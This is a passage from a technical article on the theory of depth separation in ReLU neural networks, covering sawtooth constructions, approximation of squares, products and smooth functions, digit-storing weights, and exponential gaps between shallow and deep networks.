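The constants make this theorem's guarantee weak for small k. For k = 5, the deep network has 387 nodes, and the theorem shows only that a five-layer network needs more than 32. The lower bound for the shallow network first exceeds the size of the deep one at k = 13, where a 13-layer network needs more than 8,192 nodes and the deep network has 6,603 nodes in 4,402 layers. The true gap is far larger. For k = 5, the target has 2^129 pieces, so by the (w + 1)^l limit a network with five hidden layers needs about 292 million neurons to represent it exactly. Arora and colleagues show that even approximating Telgarsky's target takes on the order of 2^(k^2) neurons, rather than 2^k.

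Telgarsky's bound is lower because it covers many kinds of node besides the ReLU. His "semi-algebraic gates" test the signs of polynomials in their inputs to choose which polynomial to output. They include the gates in convolutional networks that output the largest of several inputs, and the product gates in sum-product networks. The permitted number of nodes falls as the gates get more complicated. For gates that take the maximum of r numbers, which involves r(r − 1) comparisons, the limit of 2^k nodes is divided by r(r − 1).

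A network of product gates can build polynomials whose degree doubles with every layer, and a high-degree polynomial can cross the height 1/2 many times within a single piece. Telgarsky therefore counts crossings instead of pieces. To cover all these gates at once, his upper bound on crossings has k^2 in the exponent, where the bound for ReLU networks has k. With 2^k nodes, the bound is about 2^(k^3) crossings, so the target needs about k^3 compositions to exceed it.

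The theorem also covers boosted decision trees, which are weighted sums of trees that sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests. Their lower bound is much higher, at about 2^(k^3) tree nodes in total. Along a straight line through the input space, a tree's output is piecewise constant, with no more pieces than the tree has nodes. A boosted model adds trees without feeding one into another, so its crossings grow roughly in proportion to its size.

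For ReLU networks alone, the deep network can be much shallower. Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021) use the hat function composed L^2 + 2 times, for any L ≥ 2. A deep network represents this function with 2L^2 + 4 layers and 3L^2 + 6 nodes, while every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L nodes has an L1 error of at least 1/32. The lower bound on the shallow network's size exceeds the deep network's size from L = 8 onward, and at L = 8 the two are 256 and 198 nodes. Zhao and NYU Tandon both teach the theorem with this quadratic depth.

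### What each added layer saves

Networks with between one and m hidden layers can also compute the same sawtooth. Since h_20 is the hat applied 20 times, we can split the 20 applications into l equal groups. Each group is a sawtooth with 2^(20/l) pieces, which one hidden layer of 2^(20/l) neurons computes exactly. Stacking the l layers gives h_20 with l × 2^(20/l) neurons.

The piece count shows how close this is to the minimum. If the layers have widths w_1, …, w_l, the product (w_1 + 1) × … × (w_l + 1) must be at least 2^20. For a given total, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so the network needs at least l × (2^(20/l) − 1) neurons. (The published bound of Arora and colleagues is about half of l × 2^(20/l).)

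| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Lower bound on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 124 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 75 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 20 |

Adding a second hidden layer removes 1,046,528 neurons, 99.8% of what depth saves here. It divides the network's size by 512, and all the later layers together divide it by another 51. Going from ten layers to twenty saves no neurons in this construction, because one layer of four neurons computes the same function as two layers of two.

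Adding a second hidden layer reduces the number of weights by only about a factor of three. Each of the 1,024 neurons in the second layer takes input from all 1,024 in the first, so the network has about 1.05 million nonzero weights and biases, compared with 3.1 million for a single hidden layer. No other network with two hidden layers can use many fewer. If a second-layer neuron takes input from d neurons, its weighted sum has at most d + 1 linear pieces, so it switches on or off at most d + 1 times. Adding these switches over all the neurons shows that the network can't have more bends than weights. Since h_20 has 1,048,575 bends, the network needs at least that many weights.

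Adding a layer with a single neuron between the two wide layers solves this problem. The neuron collects the output of the first sawtooth and passes it on as one number. The network then has three hidden layers, of widths 1,024, 1 and 1,024, and only 6,142 nonzero weights and biases. Going from one hidden layer to two reduces the number of neurons by a factor of 512, but the number of weights and biases only by a factor of about three. Adding the one-neuron layer reduces the number of weights and biases by a further factor of about 170.

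*Nearly-tight VC-dimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* generalizes the trade-off in terms of parameters. Suppose a network with W parameters and L layers stays within 1/2 of the alternating values 0, 1, 0, 1, … at 2^m consecutive whole numbers. Then m is at most a constant times L log(W/L). For fixed L, W must therefore grow exponentially with m, but at a lower rate when L is larger.

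Arora and colleagues also let the width grow with the depth, which makes the gap more than exponential. For every k, they describe functions that a network with k^2 hidden layers of k neurons each can represent, but that require at least k^(k+1)/2 − 1 neurons in a network with k hidden layers. For k = 5, the deeper network has 125 neurons in 25 hidden layers, while a network with five hidden layers needs at least 7,812.

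### Fixed depths with one input

In the table, moving from four hidden layers to two raises the width from 32 to 1,024, which is 32 squared. Halving the number of layers squares the width for a sawtooth of any size, because the width with l hidden layers is 2^(k/l). At any two fixed depths, both widths grow exponentially with k, but each is a fixed power of the other.

A function of one input can't need exponentially more neurons at one fixed depth than at another. A network with l hidden layers of width w has at most (w + 1)^l pieces on [0,1], and a single hidden layer can reproduce any function with p pieces using p neurons. For example, one hidden layer of 1,030,301 neurons can exactly reproduce, on that interval, any function computed by three hidden layers of 100 neurons. That is a large increase, but for a fixed l it is only polynomial in w. With one input, an exponential gap therefore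 requires the number of layers to grow, as it does with k in Telgarsky's theorems.

Functions that depend on their many inputs in an essentially one-dimensional way cannot give a superpolynomial gap between depth 3 and any larger fixed depth. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed this in 2020, as *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) recounts. Functions that make fuller use of many inputs can give such a gap, and *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proved exponential gaps between all adjacent fixed depths.

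### Steep functions and rare functions

For functions of one input, the gap between shallow and deep networks can be exponential at a fixed error only if the slopes grow exponentially, as the sawtooth's do. One hidden layer can come within ε of any function on [0,1] that is nowhere steeper than C by joining evenly spaced points on its graph, which takes at most C/(2ε) neurons, rounded up. If the function is nowhere steeper than 100, 5,000 neurons are enough for an error of 0.01, however complicated the function is. When slopes stay bounded, depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons only if the permitted error shrinks.

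Steepness also affects what the theorems imply about learning from data. Some standard estimates of how much data a network needs depend on its Lipschitz constant. Telgarsky warned in 2015 that for the sawtooth, where this constant is 2^k, such an estimate can hide the benefit of depth entirely. Estimates based on the number of nodes and layers still show this benefit.

Functions that are as hard as the sawtooth for a shallow network, yet need few neurons in a deep one, are also rare. The deep networks in the main theorem of Telgarsky's 2016 paper, with about k^3 layers and nodes, can produce an alternating pattern on about 2^(k^3) points. But a second theorem shows that if only about k^9 points (ignoring logarithmic factors) are given random labels, such a network will very probably mislabel at least a quarter of them, whatever its weights. Most patterns are too irregular for repeated folding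 to produce, so they need many neurons at any depth. Telgarsky left open the problem of describing all the functions that shallower networks can't approximate well, and suggested that knowing their structure could lead to algorithms for finding it in data.

None of these theorems is about training. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* say that gradient descent, the usual training method, is unlikely to find the weights of the deep sawtooth network.

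## Which useful functions can be built from sawtooths?

Subtracting a few scaled-down sawtooths from x approximates x² very accurately. Squares can be used to build products, products to build polynomials, and polynomials to approximate smooth functions in general. As the permitted error shrinks, depth saves exponentially many neurons for squares, products and polynomials, but most of that saving disappears for general smooth functions.

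### Squaring a number

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, approximates x² on [0,1] by

f_m(x) = x − h_1(x)/4 − h_2(x)/16 − … − h_m(x)/4^m.

At x = 0.3, the sawtooths h_1, h_2 and h_3 equal 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The estimate of x² starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.15, 0.10 and then 0.09375, while the true value is 0.09.

The formula works because f_m joins points on the parabola, spaced 1/2^m apart, with straight lines. With m = 0 there is one line, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The line joining the parabola's points at a and b lies (x − a)(b − x) above the parabola. This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is (b − a)²/4, so its maximum depends only on the interval's width. Halving the spacing replaces each line with two that meet on the parabola at the old midpoint, which lowers the graph by a triangle of that height. The intervals at each step are equally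 wide, so the triangles have equal heights and form a sawtooth. At step s there are 2^(s−1) triangles of height 1/4^s, which together make h_s(x)/4^s.

After m steps the intervals are 1/2^m wide, so the maximum error is 1/4^(m+1). For m = 3 that is 0.0039, and the error at x = 0.3 is 0.00375. This method works only for quadratics. For x³ the triangles would be taller on the right than on the left, so no single sawtooth could remove them.

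To compute f_m, the sawtooth network needs one more neuron in each layer after the first to carry the running total. The first layer doesn't need one because the total there is x, which the hat's first neuron already supplies. The total never falls below x², so it is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The network therefore has m hidden layers and 3m − 1 neurons. Published versions are similar. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a width of at most 5, and *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) describes a version with three neurons per layer and no weight larger than 1.

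Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, reached a similar result in the same month without subtracting sawtooths. Their networks also contain step units, which output 1 for a positive total and 0 otherwise. A chain of step units extracts the first n binary digits of x. The square is then a sum of terms in which a digit b multiplies a number y between 0 and 1. A single neuron can compute each term as ReLU(y + 2b − 2), which equals y when b is 1 and 0 when b is 0. The error is at most 1/2^(n−1). Each extra digit halves this bound, whereas each extra sawtooth divides the error by four.

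Sources differ on who first used sawtooths to approximate x². *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) credits Telgarsky with the approximation and Yarotsky only with extending it to multiplication. Yarotsky credits Telgarsky with the sawtooth but presents the sum of sawtooths that approximates x² as a new observation.

### Squaring with a fixed number of layers

Because the slope of x² never exceeds 2, depth starts to matter only as the permitted error ε shrinks. Over an interval of width w, even the best straight line misses x² by w²/8 somewhere. A function with p pieces has at least one piece of width 1/p or more, so its maximum error is at least 1/(8p²). Combining this with the limit of (w_1 + 1) × … × (w_l + 1) pieces gives a minimum size for each number of hidden layers:

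| Maximum error | Neurons in the deep network | Minimum, one hidden layer | Minimum, two | Minimum, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 11 (4 layers) | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 10^−6 | 26 (9 layers) | 353 | 36 | 14 |
| 10^−12 | 56 (19 layers) | 353,553 | 1,188 | 94 |

At an error of 10^−3, depth has little practical benefit, since 12 neurons in one layer are enough. At an error of 10^−12, the single-layer network is more than 6,000 times larger than the deep one. The minimums for two and four layers come only from counting linear pieces, so networks of those depths may need more neurons.

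Yarotsky proved the general form of this bound. For any function that has continuous second derivatives and is not affine, a network with l hidden layers needs at least c·ε^(−1/(2l)) neurons to approximate it to within ε, where the positive constant c depends on the function and on l. The bound holds because the function curves somewhere, and a long straight piece cannot closely approximate a curve. At any fixed depth, the required size therefore grows at least as fast as a power of 1/ε, while the deep network for x² needs only about 1.5 log₂(1/ε) neurons.

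The number of neurons needed to approximate x² on [0, 1] must grow at least logarithmically in 1/error. N neurons produce at most 2^N linear pieces, however they are arranged, and an error of 10^−6 takes 354 pieces, so the network needs at least nine neurons. Liang and Srikant proved a logarithmic lower bound for every strongly convex function (one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere), and it holds even for networks with step units.

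### From squares to products and polynomials

Multiplication follows from the identity xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. To keep every input between 0 and 1, a network can square half of each number and double the result:

xy = 2 × [((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²].

The product xy equals 2[((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²], so three squaring networks side by side can approximate it. With m sawtooths in each, they use 9m − 3 neurons in total, and the error is at most 1/4^m for inputs between 0 and 1. For x = 0.3, y = 0.6 and m = 3, the three approximate squares are 0.20625, 0.025 and 0.09375, which give a product of 0.175 instead of 0.18. An error below one in a million requires m = 10 and 87 neurons. To handle negative inputs, the network first takes the absolute value of each number it squares, which ReLUs compute exactly. If either input is 0, the two remaining squares cancel and the output is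 exactly 0.

Repeated multiplication gives x³, x⁴ and so on, and a weighted sum of powers is a polynomial. In a simple chain, each multiplication adds about log(1/ε) layers. Liang and Srikant's method is shallower because the network computes the digits of x once and reuses them for every power, so each power adds one layer. A degree-p polynomial whose coefficients' absolute values sum to at most 1 takes on the order of p log(p/ε) ReLUs.

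They also extend the result to functions that polynomials approximate very quickly. If the n-th derivative never exceeds n! for all n up to about log₂(1/ε), as is true of sin x, then a polynomial of degree about log₂(1/ε) is accurate enough, and the network has on the order of log²(1/ε) neurons. For functions of this kind that also curve, the gap between deep and shallow networks is exponential, as it is for x². All these constructions depend on how efficiently a network can represent the sawtooth. *Efficient Approximation to Analytic and $L^p$ functions by Height-Augmented ReLU Networks* (2026) uses a modified architecture to represent it more efficiently, and gets better rates for several classes of analytic functions, which equal their own power series.

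### Smooth functions in general

Most functions are not smooth enough for one polynomial to work everywhere. Yarotsky's main theorem covers every function of d inputs on the unit cube whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in size. The construction has four steps:

1. Divide the cube into a grid with N cells along each side.
2. At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of degree n − 1, which matches the function's value and lower derivatives there. Near that point its error is on the order of 1/N^n.
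3. Multiply each polynomial by a bump that is 0 outside the neighbourhood of its grid point. The bumps add up to 1 everywhere.
4. Add all the products.

In the last step, it matters that the multiplication network outputs exactly 0 when either input is 0. A bump is 0 far from its grid point, so its product there is exactly 0 and contributes no error. At most 2^d products are nonzero at any input, however fine the grid.

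An error of ε requires N to be about ε^(−1/n), so there are about ε^(−d/n) grid points, and each one takes about log(1/ε) neurons. These are the costs at each stage, leaving out constants in the last three rows:

| Target | Hidden layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.5 log₂(1/ε) | 1.5 log₂(1/ε) |
| xy | 0.5 log₂(1/ε) | 4.5 log₂(1/ε) |
| Polynomial of degree p in one variable | p + log(p/ε) | p log(p/ε) |
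| sin x and functions as smooth | log(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) |
| Any function with n bounded derivatives and d inputs | log(1/ε) | ε^(−d/n) log(1/ε) |

In the last row, the logarithm is a minor factor next to a power of 1/ε. With two derivatives and an error of 0.01, that power equals 10 for one input and ten billion for ten inputs. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. Sawtooths don't remove it, because they reduce the network size needed for each local polynomial but not the number of polynomials. If the network must match the function's slopes as well as its values, the exponent rises from d/n to d/(n − 1), according to *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (2019).

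A cleverer construction cannot remove the curse of dimensionality either. A smooth function can have a small bump, or no bump, independently at each of about ε^(−d/n) places. An architecture that can approximate all such functions must be able to produce every pattern of bumps when its weights change. But a ReLU architecture with W weights can produce every pattern on at most about W² points, so W must be at least on the order of ε^(−d/(2n)), whatever the depth. If the depth grows only like a power of log(1/ε), this lower bound rises to ε^(−d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

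The proven advantage over fixed depth is also narrower for this broad class than for x². Comparing the upper bound with the fixed-depth lower bound shows a saving in neurons only if d/n is less than 1/(2l). For functions of one input (d = 1) and fixed-depth networks with three hidden layers (l = 3), this requires more than six derivatives (n > 6).

### Rapidly oscillating functions

Functions can be classified by the strength of their high frequencies instead of by their smoothness. Bresler and Nagaraj (2020) take this approach in *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth*, as Barron did for networks with a single hidden layer. Their approximation rates do not depend on the number of inputs.

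Layers can split the frequency of a cosine between them, as they can with a sawtooth. A single hidden layer needs on the order of ω neurons to approximate cos(ωt) on [−1, 1]. With two hidden layers, the first can compute a triangle wave of frequency √ω and the second a cosine of frequency √ω, using about √ω neurons each. With D hidden layers, each layer needs about ω^(1/D) neurons.

To approximate a general function, Bresler and Nagaraj write it as an average of cosines, draw a random sample of them and build each one from sawtooths. Their K-th class contains the functions for which the average of |frequency|^(1/K), weighted by the strength of each frequency, is finite. A larger K admits rougher functions. With K hidden layers and N neurons, the squared L2 error falls like 1/N. With D < K hidden layers, it falls like N^(−D/K), and they prove that no network of that depth can improve on this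 rate for the whole class.

For K = 4 and 10,000 neurons, the squared error is about 1/10,000 with four hidden layers, 1/100 with two and 1/10 with one, ignoring constants. Matching the four-layer network's error would take about 10^8 neurons with two hidden layers and 10^16 with one. The hard functions in the proof are cosines of one variable, so the number of neurons a shallower network needs grows as a power of the four-layer network's neuron count, not exponentially.

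Bresler and Nagaraj also point out that for functions whose high frequencies are very weak, a single hidden layer can achieve error rates similar to those of deep networks. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* makes the broader claim that shallow networks do as well as deep ones when a class has no curse of dimensionality. That claim is too broad for ReLU networks at very small errors, since x² has only one input and still needs depth.

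### Storing a function in the digits of its weights

The bound is ε^(−d/(2n)) weights, while local polynomials use ε^(−d/n). For n = 2 derivatives, d = 10 inputs and an error of ε = 0.01, these are 100,000 and ten billion weights. Yarotsky's 2016 paper did not close this gap, but it gave a first improvement for functions of one variable with slope at most 1. Plain interpolation of these functions takes about 1/ε neurons. Yarotsky interpolates on a coarser grid and then corrects each interval with one of a limited set of shapes. The network computes each shape only once and connects it to every interval that uses it. This takes only four hidden layers and reduces the size by a factor of about log(1/ε). The wiring now depends on the target function, so the connections hold part of the information about it.

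*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) describes a network that starts with a coarse interpolation and refines it using corrections stored in the digits of its weights. For each coarse patch, one weight holds a long string of digits that lists the corrections for all the finer cells inside the patch. The network finds the weight for the patch containing x, then reads that weight's digits one at a time until it reaches the right cell. Each step outputs the leading digit and shifts the rest up one place, much as the hat function does with the digits of its input.

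Suppose the target function has one input and slope at most 1, and the permitted error is one millionth. Ignoring constant factors, any method must store about a million bits to specify the function to that accuracy. Ordinary interpolation spreads these bits over a million weights. The digit method stores them in about a thousand weights of a thousand bits each, and uses about a thousand layers to read them.

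*The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) extends the method to any degree of smoothness. For functions of d variables with n derivatives, the error of a network with W weights falls like W^(−2n/d), which matches the lower bound, instead of W^(−n/d). Networks with fewer layers can achieve intermediate rates.

The faster rates have three drawbacks. First, the depth must grow as a power of W, and almost in proportion to W for the fastest rate. Second, the weights cannot depend continuously on the target function, so an arbitrarily small change in the function can make the weights jump. Yarotsky proved that these two drawbacks are unavoidable. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect the jumps to make such networks hard to train by gradient methods, though they did not test this. Third, the number of digits needed in each weight that stores the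 function grows as a power of 1/ε.

Later work found how the best error depends on width and depth together. Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, proved a rate of (NL)^(−2n/d) for width N and depth L on broader classes of functions, which is optimal up to logarithms. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the remaining logarithmic gap. The exact rate for functions with smoothness n is

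(N² L² log N)^(−n/d),

and networks whose weights never exceed 1 in size achieve it. Allowing weights to grow as a power of the width does not improve it.

Storing binary digits in base 3 makes them easier for a ReLU network to extract. The network is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump from digit 0 to digit 1 with a ramp. In base 2, an m-digit string starting with 0 and one starting with 1 can differ by as little as 1/2^m, so the ramp's slope must grow exponentially with m. In base 3 with only the digits 0 and 1, every string starting with 0 is at most 1/6 and every string starting with 1 is at least 1/3. The ramp ReLU(6θ − 1) − ReLU(6θ − 2) therefore reads the first digit of the stored number θ exactly, and its slope is 6 for strings of any length.

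The other idea is to store differences. The Taylor coefficients of a smooth function change gradually from one grid point to the next, and so do the changes themselves. After enough rounds of taking differences, the numbers are small enough to store in one digit each, and the network rebuilds the coefficients by adding the differences back up. Earlier constructions stored each coefficient separately, using about log(NL) digits per coefficient.

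Apart from log N, Nagler's rate depends only on NL, roughly the total number of neurons. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons therefore approximates general smooth functions at about the same rate as one with 1,000 layers of 10 neurons. In this case depth saves hardly any neurons, but it reduces the number of weights from about 10 million to about 100,000.

Nagler's constants hide a minimum depth that depends on the smoothness and the number of inputs but not on the error. The fixed-depth bound for curved functions implies that this minimum is at least about n/d hidden layers. ReLU networks need this depth because the ReLU is piecewise linear. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks with smooth activations reach optimal rates at constant depth, and gives a contrasting lower bound for ReLU networks.

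Nagler uses these rates to prove that, given k noisy samples of a function, the network of suitable size that fits them best estimates the function with an expected squared error on the order of k^(−2n/(2n+d)), the best rate any method can achieve. The theorem assumes that someone can find this network.

### Self-similar functions

Depth again gives exponential savings for functions that contain small copies of themselves. In *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2019) compare deep networks of fixed width with free-knot linear splines, which are essentially the functions of one variable that a single hidden layer computes. This comparison is fairer than one with splines on a fixed grid, because a free-knot spline can place its bends where they best fit the target function.

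"Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks" proves that a deep network of fixed width can reproduce any spline with n bends using a number of parameters proportional to n. A deep network therefore needs at most a constant factor more parameters than a spline to reach the same error. For certain classes of self-similar functions it needs far fewer, because its error falls exponentially with the number of parameters, while the error of splines falls only as a power of that number.

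The Takagi function is a simple example. It comes from the formula for x² by adding the sawtooths instead of subtracting them from x, and dividing by 2^s instead of 4^s:

T(x) = h_1(x)/2 + h_2(x)/4 + h_3(x)/8 + …

The sum is continuous but has no derivative at any point. On every interval between neighbouring multiples of 1/2^k, it is a straight line plus a copy of the whole graph shrunk by a factor of 2^k. A network with 20 hidden layers and 58 neurons computes the sum of the first 20 terms, and the remaining terms add up to at most one millionth. Any straight line differs from the full-size graph by at least 1/3 somewhere, so it differs from a copy 2^18 times smaller by more than one millionth. A spline with that accuracy therefore needs a bend in each of 2^18 intervals, and a single hidden layer needs at least 262,144 neurons.

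A deep network can need far fewer parameters to approximate a function with no derivative anywhere than a typical function with two derivatives. Daubechies and colleagues argue that such a large advantage could not occur in any traditional smoothness class, because known lower bounds on those classes apply to every method of approximation. Mathematicians know exactly which properties of a function determine how well splines or polynomials with a given number of parameters can approximate it. In 2019, no such description existed for ReLU networks, even for functions of one variable.

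## When does a single extra layer save exponentially many neurons?

With d inputs, going from depth 2 to depth 3 can shrink a network from exponential to polynomial size in d. This can't happen with one input, where the gap between two fixed depths is only polynomial. The first proof for real-valued inputs dates from 2015 and covers depths 2 and 3. A proof for every pair of adjacent depths followed in August 2026. Each proof relies on a restrictive condition, either a specially built distribution of inputs, a limit on the size of the weights, or data at an exponential distance from the origin.

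### Functions of one direction

A neuron in the first hidden layer depends on the input x only through the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩, so its output stays constant when x moves in any of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to w. A depth-2 network is therefore a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction. A radial function depends only on the distance of x from the origin, so it varies the same way in every direction from the origin, and a sum of a few one-direction functions may approximate it poorly.

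A depth-3 network approximates radial functions easily. Its first hidden layer approximates x_1², …, x_d², and the weighted sums entering the next layer add these to get the squared distance ‖x‖². The second hidden layer then applies a function of one variable to that squared distance.

Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved this contrast in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*. For every large enough d, they give an input distribution and an approximately radial function with values between −2 and 2. A depth-3 network of width on the order of d^(19/4) computes the function, but every depth-2 network of width up to c·e^(cd) has a squared L2 error of at least c, where c is a fixed positive constant. This error bound holds for weights of any size and almost any activation function, even if each neuron uses a different one.

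The proof uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. Each wave has a frequency vector that points in the wave's direction and whose length is the wave's rate of oscillation. A function that varies in only one direction contains only waves in that direction, so its frequencies lie on a line through the origin.

The error also depends on the input distribution. To keep the analysis simple, Eldan and Shamir choose the density φ², where φ is the Fourier transform of a function that equals 1 on a ball of volume one and 0 elsewhere. Weighting by φ thickens each line of frequencies into a tube with the radius of that ball. A depth-2 network with k neurons can then match only the part of the target whose frequencies lie in k tubes.

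Far from the origin, k tubes cover only about k·e^(−d) of a sphere in frequency space. In 100 dimensions, by this estimate, a billion tubes cover less than one part in 10^34. The Fourier transform of a radial function is also radial, so its weight is spread evenly over each sphere, and almost all of the weight far from the origin misses the tubes. Near the origin the tubes overlap and cover everything, so the argument works only if the target has a good share of its weight at high frequencies.

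To get such a target, Eldan and Shamir divide the region between two spheres, with radii proportional to √d, into about d² thin shells. The function is +1 or −1 on each shell, except for shells where the input density gets too close to zero, where it is 0. Each thin shell has plenty of high-frequency weight by itself, but the contributions of different shells could cancel. With random signs, they do not cancel on average, so at least one choice of signs works, though the proof does not identify it. Smoothing the jumps between shells then gives a function that a depth-3 network can compute.

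The distribution's tail is so heavy that the average distance from the origin is infinite, since the probability that an input lies further than r from the origin falls only like 1/r. Safran explains that cutting off the tail would break the proof, because a ReLU network's output can keep growing with distance and the network's error might lie entirely in the part that was cut off.

### Rapid waves on familiar distributions

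Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, replaced the special distribution with a simple one. The input is a pair of vectors x and x′, drawn uniformly and independently from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The target is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), which oscillates rapidly as the inner product changes.

For unit vectors, ⟨x, x′⟩ equals the sum of (x_i + x′_i)²/2 over all coordinates, minus 1. One hidden layer can approximate these d squares and another can compute the sine. A depth-3 network of width 16πd⁵/ε therefore comes within ε of the target everywhere, with no weight above 2πd³. A depth-2 network with weights up to 2^d needs at least 2^(c·d·log d) neurons to bring its error below a certain constant, and this bound grows faster than exponentially in d.

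The proof of the lower bound splits the target sine into polynomial components by degree. A polynomial of degree n changes sign at most n times, so no polynomial of degree below d² can approximate the sine closely. The main difficulty is therefore approximating the components of degree d² and above. A single neuron contributes little to these components because it depends on x only along one direction and on x′ only along one other. Its correlation with the target's component of degree n is at most 1/√N, where N is the number of linearly independent spherical harmonics of degree n. For d = 10 and n = 100, N is about 678 billion, so the correlation is at most about one in 823,000.

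Daniely's proof needs the limit on weights because very large outputs could make up for such small correlations. The limit, 2^d, is far larger than the weights in practical networks, but Eldan and Shamir's proof doesn't need one.

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, October 2026) adapts this method to the standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent normal variables. The target is the radial wave sin(4π√d‖x‖²). A radial target correlates only with a neuron's average over all rotations of the input, so the proof works with that average. The averaging cancels most of the neuron's high-degree components and leaves a correlation on the order of 2^(−d/4) at most, relative to the neuron's size. A depth-2 network with moderate weights therefore needs about 2^(d/4) neurons, up to polynomial factors, while a depth-3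 network needs on the order of d^(5/2)(d + log(1/ε))/ε. The proof assistant Lean 4 has verified all the paper's theorems.

### Gentle slopes

All three targets get steeper as d grows, which makes it hard to tell whether the dimension or the steepness causes the difficulty. Rescaling a function to make it gentler can't settle the question, because dividing it by its steepest slope shrinks the error that counts as a failure by the same factor, and stretching the input space spreads the data over a larger region. In 2019 Safran, Eldan and Shamir asked whether an exponential gap is possible when the slope, the error and the radius of the region are all constants. They proved that a depth-2 network of polynomial width is enough for radial functions under these conditions, so those functions can't produce an exponential gap.

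Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, found that one hidden layer also suffices for every gently sloped function on the cube [−1, 1]^d, if error is averaged uniformly over the cube. For a function with slope at most L and a root-mean-square error of ε, it is enough to have a width of

exp(O(min{(L/ε)² log(dε²/L² + 2), d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2)})).

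When L/ε is fixed and d grows, the first term in the minimum is the smaller one, and the width is polynomial in d.

Their argument also uses waves. A gently sloped function has little weight at high frequencies, so a combination of waves with frequency up to about L/ε approximates it well. These frequencies are vectors of whole numbers. A vector of length r has at most r² nonzero entries, so in d dimensions the number of such vectors grows like d to the power r². In 100 dimensions, about 64 million of them have length 2 or less. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a single hidden layer can build it. This works even if the hidden weights are random and only the output weights are fitted. The lower bound that Hsu and colleagues prove applies only to networks with such random hidden weights.

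A polynomial can still be large here, because its exponent grows like (L/ε)². Reducing the error from 1/2 to 1/10 multiplies the exponent by 25. If the allowed error is above 2/π, or about 0.64, a constant function is enough to approximate any function with slope at most 1. By the Poincaré inequality, the standard deviation of such a function over the cube is at most 2/π in any dimension.

The uniform distribution is essential. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, answered the 2019 question by proving an exponential gap for a function of constant slope on the unit ball, at constant error. Their data lie in exponentially many tiny cubes. The target is the "inner product mod 2" of two d-bit strings, which is 1 if the strings share a 1 in an odd number of positions.

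When the bit strings are scaled to fit in the unit ball, neighbouring strings are only about 1/√d apart, so a function that changes between them would have to get steeper as d grows. Safran and colleagues avoid this by adding 2d extra coordinates that don't affect the target's value. These coordinates place the cubes for different strings a constant distance apart, so the function can change gradually between cubes.

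A depth-3 network of width 2d computes the target exactly on these cubes. Its first hidden layer uses two ReLUs per pair of bits to test whether both are 1, and its second uses a zigzag function to compute whether the number of such pairs is odd or even. A depth-2 network with weights up to C has a squared error above 1/400 unless its width is at least an exponential in d divided by a power of C. For comparison, always predicting 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4. The same proof can raise the 1/400 bound to any number below 1/16.

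To prove the lower bound, Safran and colleagues start with a depth-2 network that is accurate on average and build one that is correct on every input. They replace each pair of bit strings with longer random pairs that have the same inner product mod 2, then average the network's outputs over many replacements. The replacements only flip, copy and reorder bits, so the first layer's weights can implement them without adding depth. The new network converts into a depth-2 threshold circuit for inner product mod 2. András Hajnal and colleagues had already proved that such a circuit needs exponential size if its weights are bounded.

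These are the conditions under which depth 3 beats depth 2:

| Result | Inputs | Target | Weights at depth 2 | Width needed at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | Special heavy-tailed density | Thin shells with values of ±1 | Any | e^(cd) |
| Daniely | Uniform on pairs of unit vectors | sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩) | At most 2^d | 2^(c·d·log d) |
| Safran and colleagues | Tiny cubes in the unit ball | Inner product mod 2 | At most C | e^(cd) divided by a power of C |
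| Bortolotto and colleagues | Standard Gaussian | sin(4π√d‖x‖²) | Order of d + log(1/ε) | 2^(d/4), up to polynomial factors |

### Copying a hard function

None of these proofs extends to the case where the shallower network has two hidden layers, because neurons in the second layer no longer depend on a single direction. In 2020, Vardi and Shamir's *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* ruled out an exponential gap in this case for essentially one-dimensional functions, including radial ones, when the data is radial and well behaved. For a decade, no one proved an exponential gap between any two fixed depths of 3 or more.

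Safran's theorem of August 2026 gives one at every depth. For each k ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2, there is a function with values between 0 and 1, and a distribution of inputs, such that

- a depth-(k + 1) network of width at most Cd⁴ computes the function exactly, where C is a fixed constant
- every depth-k network of width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

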